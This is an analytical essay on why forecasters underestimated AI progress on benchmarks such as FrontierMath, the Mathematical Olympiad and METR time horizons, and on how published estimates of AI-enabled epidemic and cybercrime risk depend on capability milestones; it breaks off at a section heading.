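In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. The experts gave probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the scores that AI later achieved on three older tests, of mathematics, general knowledge and reading respectively. Across all four results, the average probability was 24.6% for the experts and 9.7% for the superforecasters.

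AI researchers also expected slow progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences estimated when AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. Todd gives their median answer as about 2054. AI seems to have solved the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, in September 2026. By October, it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

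The date of 2054 depends partly on how analysts process the answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes the method for earlier rounds of what appears to be the same survey. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts fitted a curve to each person's answers and then combined the curves, and both steps required judgement. Different choices could have moved the median, but a shift of 28 years seems unlikely.

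The choice of researchers probably doesn't explain why the forecast was too late, either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many who are optimistic about their field. If this survey did, a more representative sample would have given an even later date.

The Forecasting Research Institute has also surveyed experts, superforecasters and the public repeatedly since mid-2025. In the first full report on these surveys, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The most optimistic quarter of experts gave at least 81%, and the most pessimistic quarter gave 30% or less.

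The panel also underestimated progress on FrontierMath, the test of very hard mathematics. Only 23% of its experts and 6% of the public expected AI to more or less solve the test by the end of 2030. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, forecast higher scores than most, at 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. AI had already scored 40% by the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. Todd's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, was also above average, at 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

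An AI model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that it can complete at a given success rate. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the time horizon at an 80% success rate for the end of 2026. The median forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, up from a starting value of 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

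### Outdated knowledge of current models

If forecasters erred because they didn't know what models could already do, their errors should be about as large as the gap between the results they had seen and the current ones. Their forecasts should also be much more accurate when they see the current results.

The time horizon forecast started from an outdated figure. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, almost two weeks before the survey opened, but METR had not yet published the model's time horizon. The survey's organisers gave participants the latest published figure, 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to grow 2.3-fold, to 3.4 hours. The same growth from Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours would have given a forecast of about 7 hours, so the outdated starting value roughly halved the forecast.

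Outdated information also affected the AI Digest survey's revenue forecast. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* explains that the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion used numbers for OpenAI from August 2024. By December 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic alone were at about $6.4 billion. If respondents had started there and expected the same 3.4-fold growth, they would have forecast about $22 billion, which removes about half of the error in proportional terms. The other half remains because revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year, faster than they expected.

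However, knowing about newer models doesn't always lead to better forecasts. The AI Digest respondents, who answered by January 2025, gave a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of that year, and the result was 40.7%. Todd answered the panel's question at least six months later but gave a lower figure for a date a year further away, and most of the panel went lower still. Todd describes these forecasts as rushed, and people in the two surveys may have had different ideas of what counted as a valid score. Even so, lack of recent information can't be the main reason the later forecasts were worse.

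It can't explain the Olympiad forecast either. No model was close to a gold medal in October 2022, so even a participant with perfect knowledge of every existing system would have had to predict nearly three years of progress.

### Percentage points and log-odds

A forecaster who expects scores to rise by the same number of points each year will usually be wrong when progress is steady in log-odds. If a model's score starts at 5% and improves by 1 in log-odds every year, the yearly scores will be about 5%, 13%, 28%, 51%, 74% and 89%.

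In the second year, the forecaster has seen the score rise 8 points and predicts that it will rise another 8 every year. The forecast for two years later is 29%, but the result is 51%. At 8 points a year, the score would take more than nine years to reach 89%, but it takes four. After the score rises from 51% to 74%, the same reasoning leads to a forecast of 97%, which is too high. If this explanation is right, forecasts should be too low when scores start low and too high when they approach the top.

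The AI Digest survey shows roughly this pattern. Respondents guessed too low on Cybench and OSWorld, which started at 35% and 24.5%, and too high on SWE-bench Verified, which started at 55% (71.7% counting o3). But three benchmarks could easily show the pattern by chance, and FrontierMath, which had the lowest starting score, doesn't fit.

Todd admits making this mistake in early 2025, and also misjudged whether progress would slow down. Todd corrected both mistakes by the end of the year and made more accurate forecasts afterwards. Because the two corrections came together, it's impossible to say how much each one helped.

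FrontierMath suggests that the choice of scale can matter less than the choice of starting point. At the end of 2024, the best score jumped from 2% to 24% when OpenAI announced its results for o3. Someone forecasting the score for the end of 2026 a year later could have measured the previous year's progress from either figure:

| Starting score, late 2024 | Score at the end of 2025 | Forecast for the end of 2026, same gain in points | Forecast for the end of 2026, same gain in log-odds |
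|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 40.7% | 57% | 60% |
| 2% | 40.7% | 79% | 96% |

The actual score was already 94% in September 2026. Using log-odds would have improved both forecasts, but by only 3 points when measured from the higher starting score of 24%. Measuring from 2% instead would have improved them by 22 to 36 points. A forecaster had no obvious reason to ignore the newest result, so a year of data on one test is a poor basis for a forecast on any scale.

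The revenue forecast is further evidence that using the wrong scale doesn't fully explain the low forecasts. According to Epoch AI, many respondents who explained their answers expected revenue to double or triple in a year. They were already thinking in proportional terms, but the multiple they chose was too small.

Some respondents forecast higher scores than were possible on RE-Bench, which measures performance on seven open-ended problems in AI research. A score of 0 matches the code that a model starts with, and 1 matches a human expert. Epoch AI calculates that the highest possible average is about 1.82. On tests scored from 0% to 100%, converting scores to log-odds prevents such forecasts, because no finite value corresponds to more than 100%.

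### Expecting a faster trend to fade

AI progress sped up in 2024. Todd recalls that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. Todd's forecasts were often about halfway between the older and faster trends, so they were too low when progress stayed on the faster one.

Forecasting a rate between the old and new trends was reasonable, since many bursts of progress do end. But if the faster trend continues, such forecasts fall further short the further ahead they look. Suppose the length of task AI can handle doubles every four months on the new trend and every 12 months on the old one. After one year, that length would be eight times its starting value on the new trend and twice its starting value on the old one. After three years, it would be 512 times on the new trend and eight times on the old one.

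The panel's forecasts from spring 2026 imply a slowdown much larger than that. The median expert predicted growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which is a doubling about every seven months. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when AI would reach 8 hours, and the median expert gave a 50% chance of this by 2030. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours takes only 1.2 doublings, so the two answers together imply a doubling roughly every three years after 2026.

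Medians from separate questions can be inconsistent, because the median answers may come from different people. Some experts may also have had reasons to expect a slowdown, such as limits on computing power. But a fourfold or fivefold drop in pace is too large for rounding to explain. The superforecasters' date for 8 hours was 2028, which implies a much milder slowdown. The public's date was 2037.

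Forecasters who gave more weight to the recent pace of progress did better. In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog about AI, made ten predictions for the year, giving five a probability of about 80% and five about 20%. Several people said these were probably too optimistic. By mid-August, AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted. One of the 80% predictions was that AI would solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, and several systems got perfect scores in July.

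Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that the most successful forecasters of AI's abilities extended straight lines on logarithmic charts and believed the results, even when they sounded like science fiction. An example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, an early scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked on *AI 2027*. Its technical predictions mostly held up, including an estimate of the size of the largest training run in 2024, but its political and cultural ones mostly failed. This is suggestive, but looking only at successful forecasters doesn't show how often their method fails, and plenty of other people have extended a line on a chart and been wrong.

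The change of pace in 2024 can't explain the errors from the 2022 tournament, because participants had stopped forecasting more than a year earlier. They must have expected slow progress for some other reason.

### Relying on slow historical change

Superforecasters often begin with a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. This usually works well, because most predictions that something will change the world within three years are wrong. It works badly for a technology that really is improving quickly, particularly if the base rate comes from technologies in general.

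If base rates were responsible, superforecasters should have done worse than experts on AI but better on technologies that advanced less than expected. The 2022 tournament provides a small test. The Forecasting Research Institute found that both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable energy cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines removed 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000.

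Superforecasters expected less change than experts did in both AI and climate technology. They were more accurate than the experts on climate technology and less accurate on AI, as the base-rate explanation predicts. But the climate evidence is only two results, and experts may have been more enthusiastic about their own fields. The two groups were about equally accurate over the whole tournament, so the superforecasters' errors on AI don't reflect a general lack of skill.

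Individual participants in the tournament failed to beat either of two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. The median forecast was probably slightly better than the no-change rule but not the trend rule. The comparison covered all 38 questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, so it doesn't show that extending trends would have predicted the AI results.

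Cautious forecasts of AI's effects on the economy have also remained accurate, although similar caution about test scores proved wrong. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by late 2026, and there hasn't been one.

Experts' long-range estimates can move a lot once they see more progress. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) asked 2,778 researchers in October 2023 when machines would be able to do every task better than people. As a group, the researchers gave a 50% chance of this by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. Todd (2025) reviewed the views of five kinds of experts in April 2025 and found that every group had moved its estimates earlier in recent years.

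A forecaster who expects to move a forecast date earlier next year should move it now. Repeated revisions in one direction therefore suggest that forecasters reacted too little to each new result. But a run of real surprises would produce the same pattern, and AI researchers had experienced several such surprises by 2025.

### Which groups were closest

In Todd's tally for the 18 months to October 2026, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts were closer, and leaders of AI companies expected somewhat faster progress than occurred. Todd's rule of thumb is that events these leaders predicted would happen within six months took six to 18 months.

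The ranking of superforecasters below experts agrees with the 2022 tournament, but it seems to have changed since. In the panel's more recent surveys, superforecasters expected faster progress than experts on several questions:

| Question | Date of forecast | Superforecasters | Experts | Public | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2022 | 2.3% | 8.6% | Not given | Reached in July 2025 |
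| AI beats superforecasters' score on ForecastBench | Published February 2026 | 2028 | 2030 | 2033 | Likely parity by July 2026 |
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | April–May 2026 | 3.5 hours | 3.4 hours | 3 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| 80% time horizon of 8 hours | April–May 2026 | 2028 | 2030 | 2037 | Open |

Superforecasters also raised their estimate of AI's long-term importance more than experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups twice, nine months apart, to place AI in 2040 on a ten-level scale of technologies, on which credit cards are at level 7 and electricity is at level 8. The superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 levels and the experts' by 0.20. This suggests that superforecasters, if they do rely on base rates, will set them aside when the evidence changes.

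The meaning of superforecasters' recent answers is disputed. ForecastBench compares AI systems' forecasts with a score that superforecasters achieved in 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the panel's answers described superforecasters as the group most optimistic about AI's progress in forecasting, because they gave the earliest date for AI to reach that score. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected that many of them had chosen an early date because they thought the test favoured AI. Many questions concerned weather, sport or financial data, which AI systems can easily access. Developers could also enter new systems every two weeks, so one might eventually pass by luck.

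Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in how people compare them with AI. Its point is still sound, and the full report included the objections that the summary left out. A forecaster might expect AI to pass a test soon because AI is improving quickly or because the test is easy, and the predicted date alone doesn't show which.

By July 2026, AI had probably matched the superforecasters' score but not beaten it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* lists more than one system at that level, which makes a lucky result less likely. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) explains that parity here means the scores are statistically indistinguishable. The panel's question required AI to win, so parity doesn't settle it. De Neufville, a forecaster who now works with an AI forecasting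 company, had written a year earlier that AI couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In August 2026, AI systems held five of the top ten places in a public forecasting competition.

The panel's first report contained a more basic error, which the Forecasting Research Institute later corrected. Experts had considered a scenario of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, in which AI would, for example, outperform any human software engineer. They forecast what share of the panel would say in December 2030 that this scenario best matched reality. The report presented their answer, 23%, as the chance that the scenario would happen.

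The corrected report describes the 23% figure as an expected share of panellists, which is different from a probability of rapid progress. A person could answer 23% because they are sure that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario, or because they see a 23% chance that progress is so fast that every member chooses it and a 77% chance that none do. Only in the second case does the person give rapid progress a 23% probability. Anyone who follows the original wording and scores the figure as a probability in 2030 will therefore misread the forecast.

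Todd's judgement that company leaders were only slightly too early depends on which predictions one counts. In April 2024, Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025. In August 2026, he predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027 (Marcus, 2026, *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*). The predictions aren't identical, but they are similar enough to suggest a two-year delay, much longer than Todd's rule of thumb allows. Critics have made mistakes too. When Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted rapid progress in mathematics in July 2025, Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

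### How much selection explains

People are more likely to share a forecast that missed by five years than one that missed by two percentage points. If this selective sharing explained most of the apparent bias, forecasts that organisers collected in advance and scored in full should show smaller errors, and those errors should fall in both directions.

This objection applies to Todd's tally. It relies heavily on Todd's own forecasts and a few questions from the panel, which Todd chose to argue in an article that people had underestimated AI. Many of the questions also had deadlines at the end of 2026, so in October Todd could already count a forecast as too low if AI had passed it, but couldn't yet count one as too high. For example, Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies' annualised revenue may prove too high.

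Choosing different forecasts gives the opposite result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions. By September, it had settled five of the 11 and marked four of those five as failures. All four overestimated how fast AI would advance. They included Musk's prediction for 2025 and an older one that AI would make radiologists obsolete. Extreme predictions attract attention, so a list of the loudest will contain many that were too early.

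The AI Digest survey is a fairer sample because its organisers fixed the questions in advance and published every result. Of its five benchmark forecasts, two were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. The FrontierMath forecast missed by less than a point. On RE-Bench, the median forecast was that AI's score would rise from 0.61 to 1.1, and it reached 1.13. Binksmith and colleagues had called this forecast bullish because it meant closing most of the gap between AI and the best human score, 1.22, in one year.

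Epoch AI notes that the RE-Bench result came from running Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven problems. Other leading models might have scored higher, in which case the forecast was somewhat too low.

These results show that large errors weren't inevitable, but the respondents were unusually confident of rapid progress, so a fast year roughly matched their expectations. Their accuracy suggests that good forecasts differed from bad ones in how fast they assumed progress would be. It is weak evidence of how well a typical biologist or member of the public would have done.

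Selection probably makes the typical error look larger than it is, but it can't explain the panel's errors on FrontierMath or the 2022 tournament's errors on the Olympiad. The organisers wrote those questions before anyone knew the answers, and the median forecast was far too low.

The choice of milestones also creates selection bias, because forecasting questions need clear rules, and tasks with clear rules are easier to train AI on. By August, AI progress in mathematics, where anyone can check an answer against a definite standard, was far ahead of the Planned Obsolescence predictions. Organising a wedding for 100 guests, which had a forecast probability of 20%, was still far beyond AI's abilities. Forecasts about messier tasks might have underestimated progress much less, or not at all.

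### What the evidence favours

The two best-supported explanations are that forecasters didn't know how good current models were and that they expected progress to be slower than it was. The first explains much of the error in forecasts covering a year or less, such as those for the time horizon and AI companies' revenue, and most of the error on the VCT. The second must explain most of the error in forecasts that reach many years ahead. Even if the researchers had known every existing model's scores in 2024, they would have moved a date of 2054 earlier only if they had also expected faster progress.

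The choice of scale probably made some forecasts worse, but there is little evidence that it was the main reason test scores rose sooner than forecast. The evidence that it mattered comes mainly from a few benchmarks and from Todd's account of getting forecasts wrong.

The forecasts can't show whether people expected slow progress because they thought the recent burst would end or because they relied on longer history. Either reason would produce forecasts below the recent trend, with larger errors at longer range. Researchers could distinguish the two by asking each participant how much AI had improved over the past year before asking for a forecast. Participants who gave the right figure but forecast slower progress would be expecting a slowdown, while those whose figure was much too low would not have known the recent trend.

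Some of the forecasts may also have been reasonable, and progress unusually fast. FrontierMath scores rose by 3.1 in log-odds in the first nine months of 2026, compared with 0.8 between o3's announcement and the end of 2025. Few sensible methods would have predicted such a large rise. Scores on different tests also tend to rise together, so the many results that have come sooner than forecast since 2024 are closer to one surprise than to a dozen separate ones.

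## How estimates of harm depend on the milestones

AI matched the best virology team years before the median forecast. The same respondents had also estimated how much the risk of an epidemic would rise if AI reached this milestone by early 2026. AI met that condition, but this doesn't by itself show that their estimate of the risk is accurate.

### Estimates of epidemic risk

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert gave a 0.3% chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median rose to 1.5% when experts assumed that AI matched the top team on the VCT. Even if such an epidemic killed only 100,000 people, the difference would be 1,200 expected deaths a year. Superforecasters gave similar answers, and some other capabilities in the study raised the estimate by about as much.

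In a separate scenario, where AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, the median estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if developers kept the weights of the best models private and guarded against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), and if companies that make DNA to order screened their customers and orders. By these estimates, the measures together would remove almost 90% of the added risk.

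One would expect the influenza scenario to get a much higher estimate, because half of non-experts making a dangerous virus is much closer to an epidemic than a high score on a written test. Instead it got the lower estimate, though the gap of 0.25 percentage points could easily be noise in a sample of 46. Perhaps respondents took a high VCT score as a sign that AI had become much better at biology in general.

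The two VCT figures also put a limit on how likely respondents thought the milestone was. The overall chance of an epidemic can't be lower than the chance of the milestone multiplied by the chance of an epidemic if AI reaches it. Someone who gives 0.3% overall and 1.5% with the milestone can therefore give the milestone at most a 20% chance, since 0.2 × 1.5% = 0.3%, and a 20% chance would leave no risk without the milestone. If the milestone had a more plausible 5% chance, the risk without it would be 0.24%. The published figures are medians and not one person's answers, but they are consistent with the late dates respondents gave for the milestone.

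### Whether the risk is now 1.5%

TIME reported the study under the headline "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict". The reasoning behind it is roughly this:

1. Experts put the yearly risk at 1.5% if AI matches the best virology team.
2. AI has matched the best virology team.
3. So the yearly risk is 1.5%.

AI has almost certainly matched the team, and it did so before the date in the scenario, which gives it longer to improve before 2028. On its own, the extra time would be a reason to estimate more than 1.5%.

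The experts' estimate was for 2028, whereas TIME described a change over the previous year. Developers and governments could add safeguards before 2028.

A more serious problem is that someone should adopt their conditional estimate only if they learn that the condition is true and learn nothing else relevant. Suppose a biologist thinks, in January 2025, that AI could match the virologists by early 2026 only after a huge leap in its general abilities. If AI does match them, the biologist sees an 80% chance that it can also guide a beginner through real laboratory work, which would make the epidemic risk 1.8%. In the other 20% of cases it can't, and the risk stays at 0.3%. The biologist's conditional estimate is therefore 0.8 × 1.8% + 0.2 × 0.3%, or 1.5%.

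AI then matches the virologists, but a trial convinces the biologist that it doesn't help beginners in a laboratory. The biologist's estimate should go back to 0.3%. This doesn't contradict the earlier answer of 1.5%, which allowed for the possibility that the AI would help beginners.

It's unclear how many of the real respondents reasoned like this, because the medians don't show what else they imagined alongside the milestone. But the explanation is plausible because they implicitly gave the milestone low odds. People who think something is almost impossible within a year would naturally imagine that a lot else must have changed for it to happen.

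But this defence could excuse almost any conditional forecast. Respondents could have said that a written test would make no difference to their estimate, but the median expert said it would multiply the risk by five. Anyone who gave that answer and now rejects it should be able to say what has changed. Good reasons include the laboratory trial, in which AI did not significantly help beginners, and a specific safeguard that did not exist before. Saying that the test must have been easier than expected is weaker if the only reason for thinking so is that AI passed, and more convincing from someone who has since read the questions and found them less demanding than expected.

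The 0.4% estimate is also conditional, so people who cite it for comfort have to meet the same standard. Its conditions included private weights for the best models, but Beam, one of the highest scorers on the VCT, has open weights. They also included a legal duty to screen DNA orders, which did not exist when TIME wrote about the study in July 2025. The 0.4% applies to the influenza scenario, so it doesn't show how far the same measures would reduce the 1.5%.

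Josh Rosenberg, the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the study, defended a more modest conclusion. He told TIME that near-term AI capabilities "could meaningfully increase the risk". That seems right to the extent that attackers lacked troubleshooting advice, among other things, and it could be true even if the risk isn't close to 1.5%.

Fifty years without such an epidemic would not settle whether the yearly risk is 0.3% or 1.5%. The chance of going that long without one would be 86% at the lower risk and 47% at the higher.

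### What forecasters thought after AI passed the test

The institute told TIME that it planned to survey the same experts again to see whether their estimates had risen as they had predicted. The closest substitute for that follow-up is the survey Parry and colleagues conducted around the laboratory trial, months after SecureBio had published o3's result. Before those forecasters learned the trial's result, their median estimate of the chance of a major outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%.

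If experts had accepted the argument based on the milestone having been met, the figure should have been nearer 1.5%. But the two surveys differed in several ways.

| | Virology study | Survey around the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Date | December 2024 to February 2025 | August 2025 or later |
| People behind the median | 46 domain experts | 47 domain experts and 30 superforecasters |
| Harm | More than 100,000 deaths | At least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage |
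| Estimate for 2028 | 0.3%, or 1.5% with the VCT milestone | 0.3% |

Parry and colleagues also noted that "human-caused" covers accidents as well as attacks. AI could make accidents more likely even if it never helps an attacker. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that AI is leading more people to attempt advanced biological work, and that some of them will be hobbyists or work in laboratories with little safety expertise.

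The later question is broader because it includes the option of $1 trillion in damage, which should have raised the estimate if it had any effect. Including superforecasters probably didn't matter much either, since their answers in the virology study were similar to the experts'. Some of the 77 may not have known about o3's result, and others may not have thought it important. This group did not put the risk at 1.5% after AI had passed the test.

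The forecasters' median estimate of outbreak risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the result of the trial. Of the 65 who answered both surveys, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. Among the 15 who had forecast the trial most accurately, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

Respondents lowered their forecasts that beginners could complete the steps of making a virus by much more than they lowered their estimates of outbreak risk. That makes sense if a lack of laboratory skill is only one of the things that prevent an outbreak. A deliberate outbreak also requires someone who wants to cause it, and accidents often involve people who already have the skill.

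Parry and colleagues then asked respondents to imagine that someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models. The median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.3% if about 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, as in the real trial. It rose to 0.7% if 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, a fivefold uplift, and to 1.3% if half succeeded.

The last figure is almost the same as the 1.25% that experts in the virology study gave when they imagined AI enabling half of non-experts to make influenza. Some of this agreement must be luck, because the trial used a harmless virus and gave people only eight weeks. Still, it suggests that forecasters think widespread success in the lab would make an outbreak about four times as likely. It also makes the fivefold increase for a written test even harder to explain, unless forecasters took the test as a sign of more than the skill it measured.

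These answers allow a rough check on whether people update as they say they will. Before the trial, the median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would succeed, and 5% did. According to the forecasters' later answers, a fall in the success rate from 25% to 5% should cut the outbreak risk by more than half, from 0.7% to 0.3%, but their actual estimates fell by a third. The comparison is loose because the imagined trial used models from 2026 and the real one used models from 2025. A forecaster could reasonably have decided that AI's help was only delayed a little. Such a check requires estimates made before the result is known, which is one reason Active Site commissioned the survey.

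### Righetti's model of a lone attacker

Another way to link AI's abilities to harm is to break an attack into steps and estimate each one. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) did this for epidemics started deliberately by one person or a very small group. The report came out before the results of the laboratory trial.

The model starts with the number of people who have a given level of training. It then estimates how many could make a virus, how many would try in a given year, whether someone would stop them, and whether an attack would grow into an epidemic. In Righetti's main scenario, AI changes two of these estimates.

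| Training | People | Could make a virus, without AI and with it | Would try in a year, without AI and with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20%, 40% | 0.3 per million, unchanged |
| Bachelor's degree in science or engineering | 20 million | 1%, 11% | 0.03 per million, 0.06 per million |
| Other | 200 million | 0.1%, 1% | 0.01 per million, 0.02 per million |

The yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

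With AI, 11 times as many people with bachelor's degrees could make a virus and twice as large a share would try, so the risk from this group rises 22-fold. The risk from people with doctorates only doubles. Since the overall risk rises about sevenfold, most of the risk without AI must come from people with doctorates, and most of the added risk from people with less training.

The increase also depends on more people wanting to try, which no test of an AI model can measure. If AI increased people's ability but not the number who want to try, the overall risk would rise roughly fourfold instead of sevenfold.

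A test score alone can satisfy the VCT condition, but Righetti's scenario requires a randomised trial in which AI enables an extra 10% of people with bachelor's degrees to make influenza virus. It also requires a panel of experts to judge that AI helps to produce satisfactory attack plans.

The Active Site trial does not meet the first requirement, because its AI group did only six percentage points better than the internet group even at producing a harmless virus. The published evidence provides no basis for raising the estimate from 0.15% to 1.0%.

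The uncertainty is very large in any case. Righetti's 90% range is 0.02% to 1.4% without AI and 0.15% to 13% with it, so the low end of the range with AI equals the central estimate without it. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) points out that experts often resort to best guesses about AI catastrophes because there is little evidence, and recommends that analysts also use methods that don't need a probability.

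Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's work and gave their own estimates. Their medians were somewhat lower than Righetti's, at 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it. Their agreement is reassuring about the arithmetic, but it is weaker evidence than 11 independent estimates would be because the reviewers had seen Righetti's analysis.

Righetti's figures are also lower than the 0.3% and 1.5% from the virology study, as they should be, because they leave out accidents, governments and larger groups. The two sets of figures are compatible, but neither confirms the other, because they depend on different conditions and the Forecasting Research Institute helped with both projects.

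### From hacking tasks to successful attacks

Hacking benchmarks raise the same problem. In the pilot study by Murray and colleagues, security experts looked at five Cybench tasks, which had taken the fastest human teams between seven minutes and five and a half hours. For each task, they assumed it was the hardest an AI model could solve and estimated the chance that a criminal group with that model would succeed in creating malware to use against a large company.

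The organisers told the experts that the chance without AI was 25%, a figure from professional forecasters. The experts thought the models of the time would raise it to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest tasks would raise it to 40–65%. If nothing else about the attack changed, a rise to 40–65% would multiply the expected harm by 1.6 to 2.6.

AI has more or less met this condition too, since Claude Mythos Preview solved every Cybench task that Anthropic ran in April 2026. But the estimate of 40% to 65% covers only one step of an attack, so it doesn't follow that this share of attacks now succeeds. It applies only if the criminals have already tricked someone at the company into giving them access, and can get round the model's safeguards or have its weights. It is also based on the company's defences as they were in early 2025, before defenders had models as capable as Mythos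 Preview.

The estimate is shaky, partly because only seven experts answered every question and they had 15 minutes for each task. The organisers split the experts into two groups, dividing people from the same organisation between the groups. Lorenz and Fritz later found that the groups' average estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points, slightly more than the 15 points between the 25% baseline and the low end of the estimate for the strongest models.

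Each group had so few people that one unusual answer could cause much of this gap. In a hypothetical group of four, one person changing their answer from 40% to 80% would move the average by ten percentage points. It is unclear whether experts on a larger panel would have agreed more closely.

The follow-up study by Murray and colleagues covered nine kinds of attack and added a second benchmark, BountyBench, which uses flaws in real software. Nine experts gave estimates for a ransomware attack, in which criminals block or steal a victim's data and demand payment. For the other eight, the researchers had AI models stand in for experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

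In seven of the nine models of attack, the AI available during the study increased the expected harm. An AI that could solve everything in both benchmarks increased it significantly further. Neither beginners nor skilled attackers consistently gained more, and no single factor explained most of the increase.

The human experts disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attackers and how often they would strike, partly because these quantities, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit. Their estimates also varied more as the benchmark tasks got harder, so the numbers are least reliable for the strongest models, the ones people most want to know about. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions.

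Small differences in wording can also distort the answers. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware questions with panels of AI models, the models gave strangely low figures for the ransom a victim would pay. The briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and a typical payment of $550,000 by those who do. Most of the models had multiplied these and started from $165,000, but the question was about the amount paid by victims who do pay. After Lorenz and Fritz stated that condition explicitly, GPT-5.1's answers were within 6% of the human median.

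### Harm under slow and rapid AI progress

Some newer forecasts assume a general level of AI progress rather than a result on one test. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts about two scenarios for 2030: slow progress, in which AI is only a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. The median expert gave a 1% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 if progress was slow, and a 5% chance if it was rapid.

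The institute's dashboard of forecasts by AI models uses a much more likely condition. On 10 September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute had four leading models predict the best score on Epoch AI's general index of AI capability for March 2027. Each model then estimated the risk of catastrophe assuming a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast. This multiplied the estimated risk of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 by 1.42, from a median of 0.47% to about 0.67%. Each model had forecast a one-in-four chance of a score at least that high, so its estimate depended less on imagining a very different world.

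Forecasts of cybercrime are easier to check, because the FBI publishes victims' reported losses every year. These losses rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The table shows the median expert's forecasts, from the same survey as the slow and rapid worlds, and a simple extrapolation of the growth from 2022 to 2025.

| | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
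| Rapid AI progress | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |
| Same growth as in 2022–2025 | $27 billion | $43 billion | $87 billion |

Experts expected losses in 2031 to be 52% higher with rapid AI progress than with slow progress. Even their forecast for rapid progress is well below the recent trend, since it implies that losses grow about 22% a year, compared with 27% from 2022 to 2025. They did not rule out that trend continuing, as they gave a one-in-four chance of losses of at least $93 billion if progress is rapid. They may have good reasons to expect growth in losses to slow, such as better fraud controls at banks, but forecasters who expected AI progress to slow have often been wrong.

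These losses don't measure AI's hacking ability. Many respondents expected deception to be a main cause, through faked voices and videos or personalised messages, and a criminal can do a lot of that with a model that would fail most Cybench tasks. The total also depends on how many victims report their losses.

The FBI's figures can show whether the forecast for one of the two scenarios was accurate, but not how much of the loss AI caused. If progress is rapid and losses reach $70 billion in 2031, the forecast for rapid progress will have been right, but nobody will know whether losses under slow progress would have been $46 billion or also $70 billion. The 2026 figure, which will arrive first, may not help much either, because a total of about $27 billion would match the old trend and fall between the two forecasts.

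## What the record implies for projecting attackers' capability

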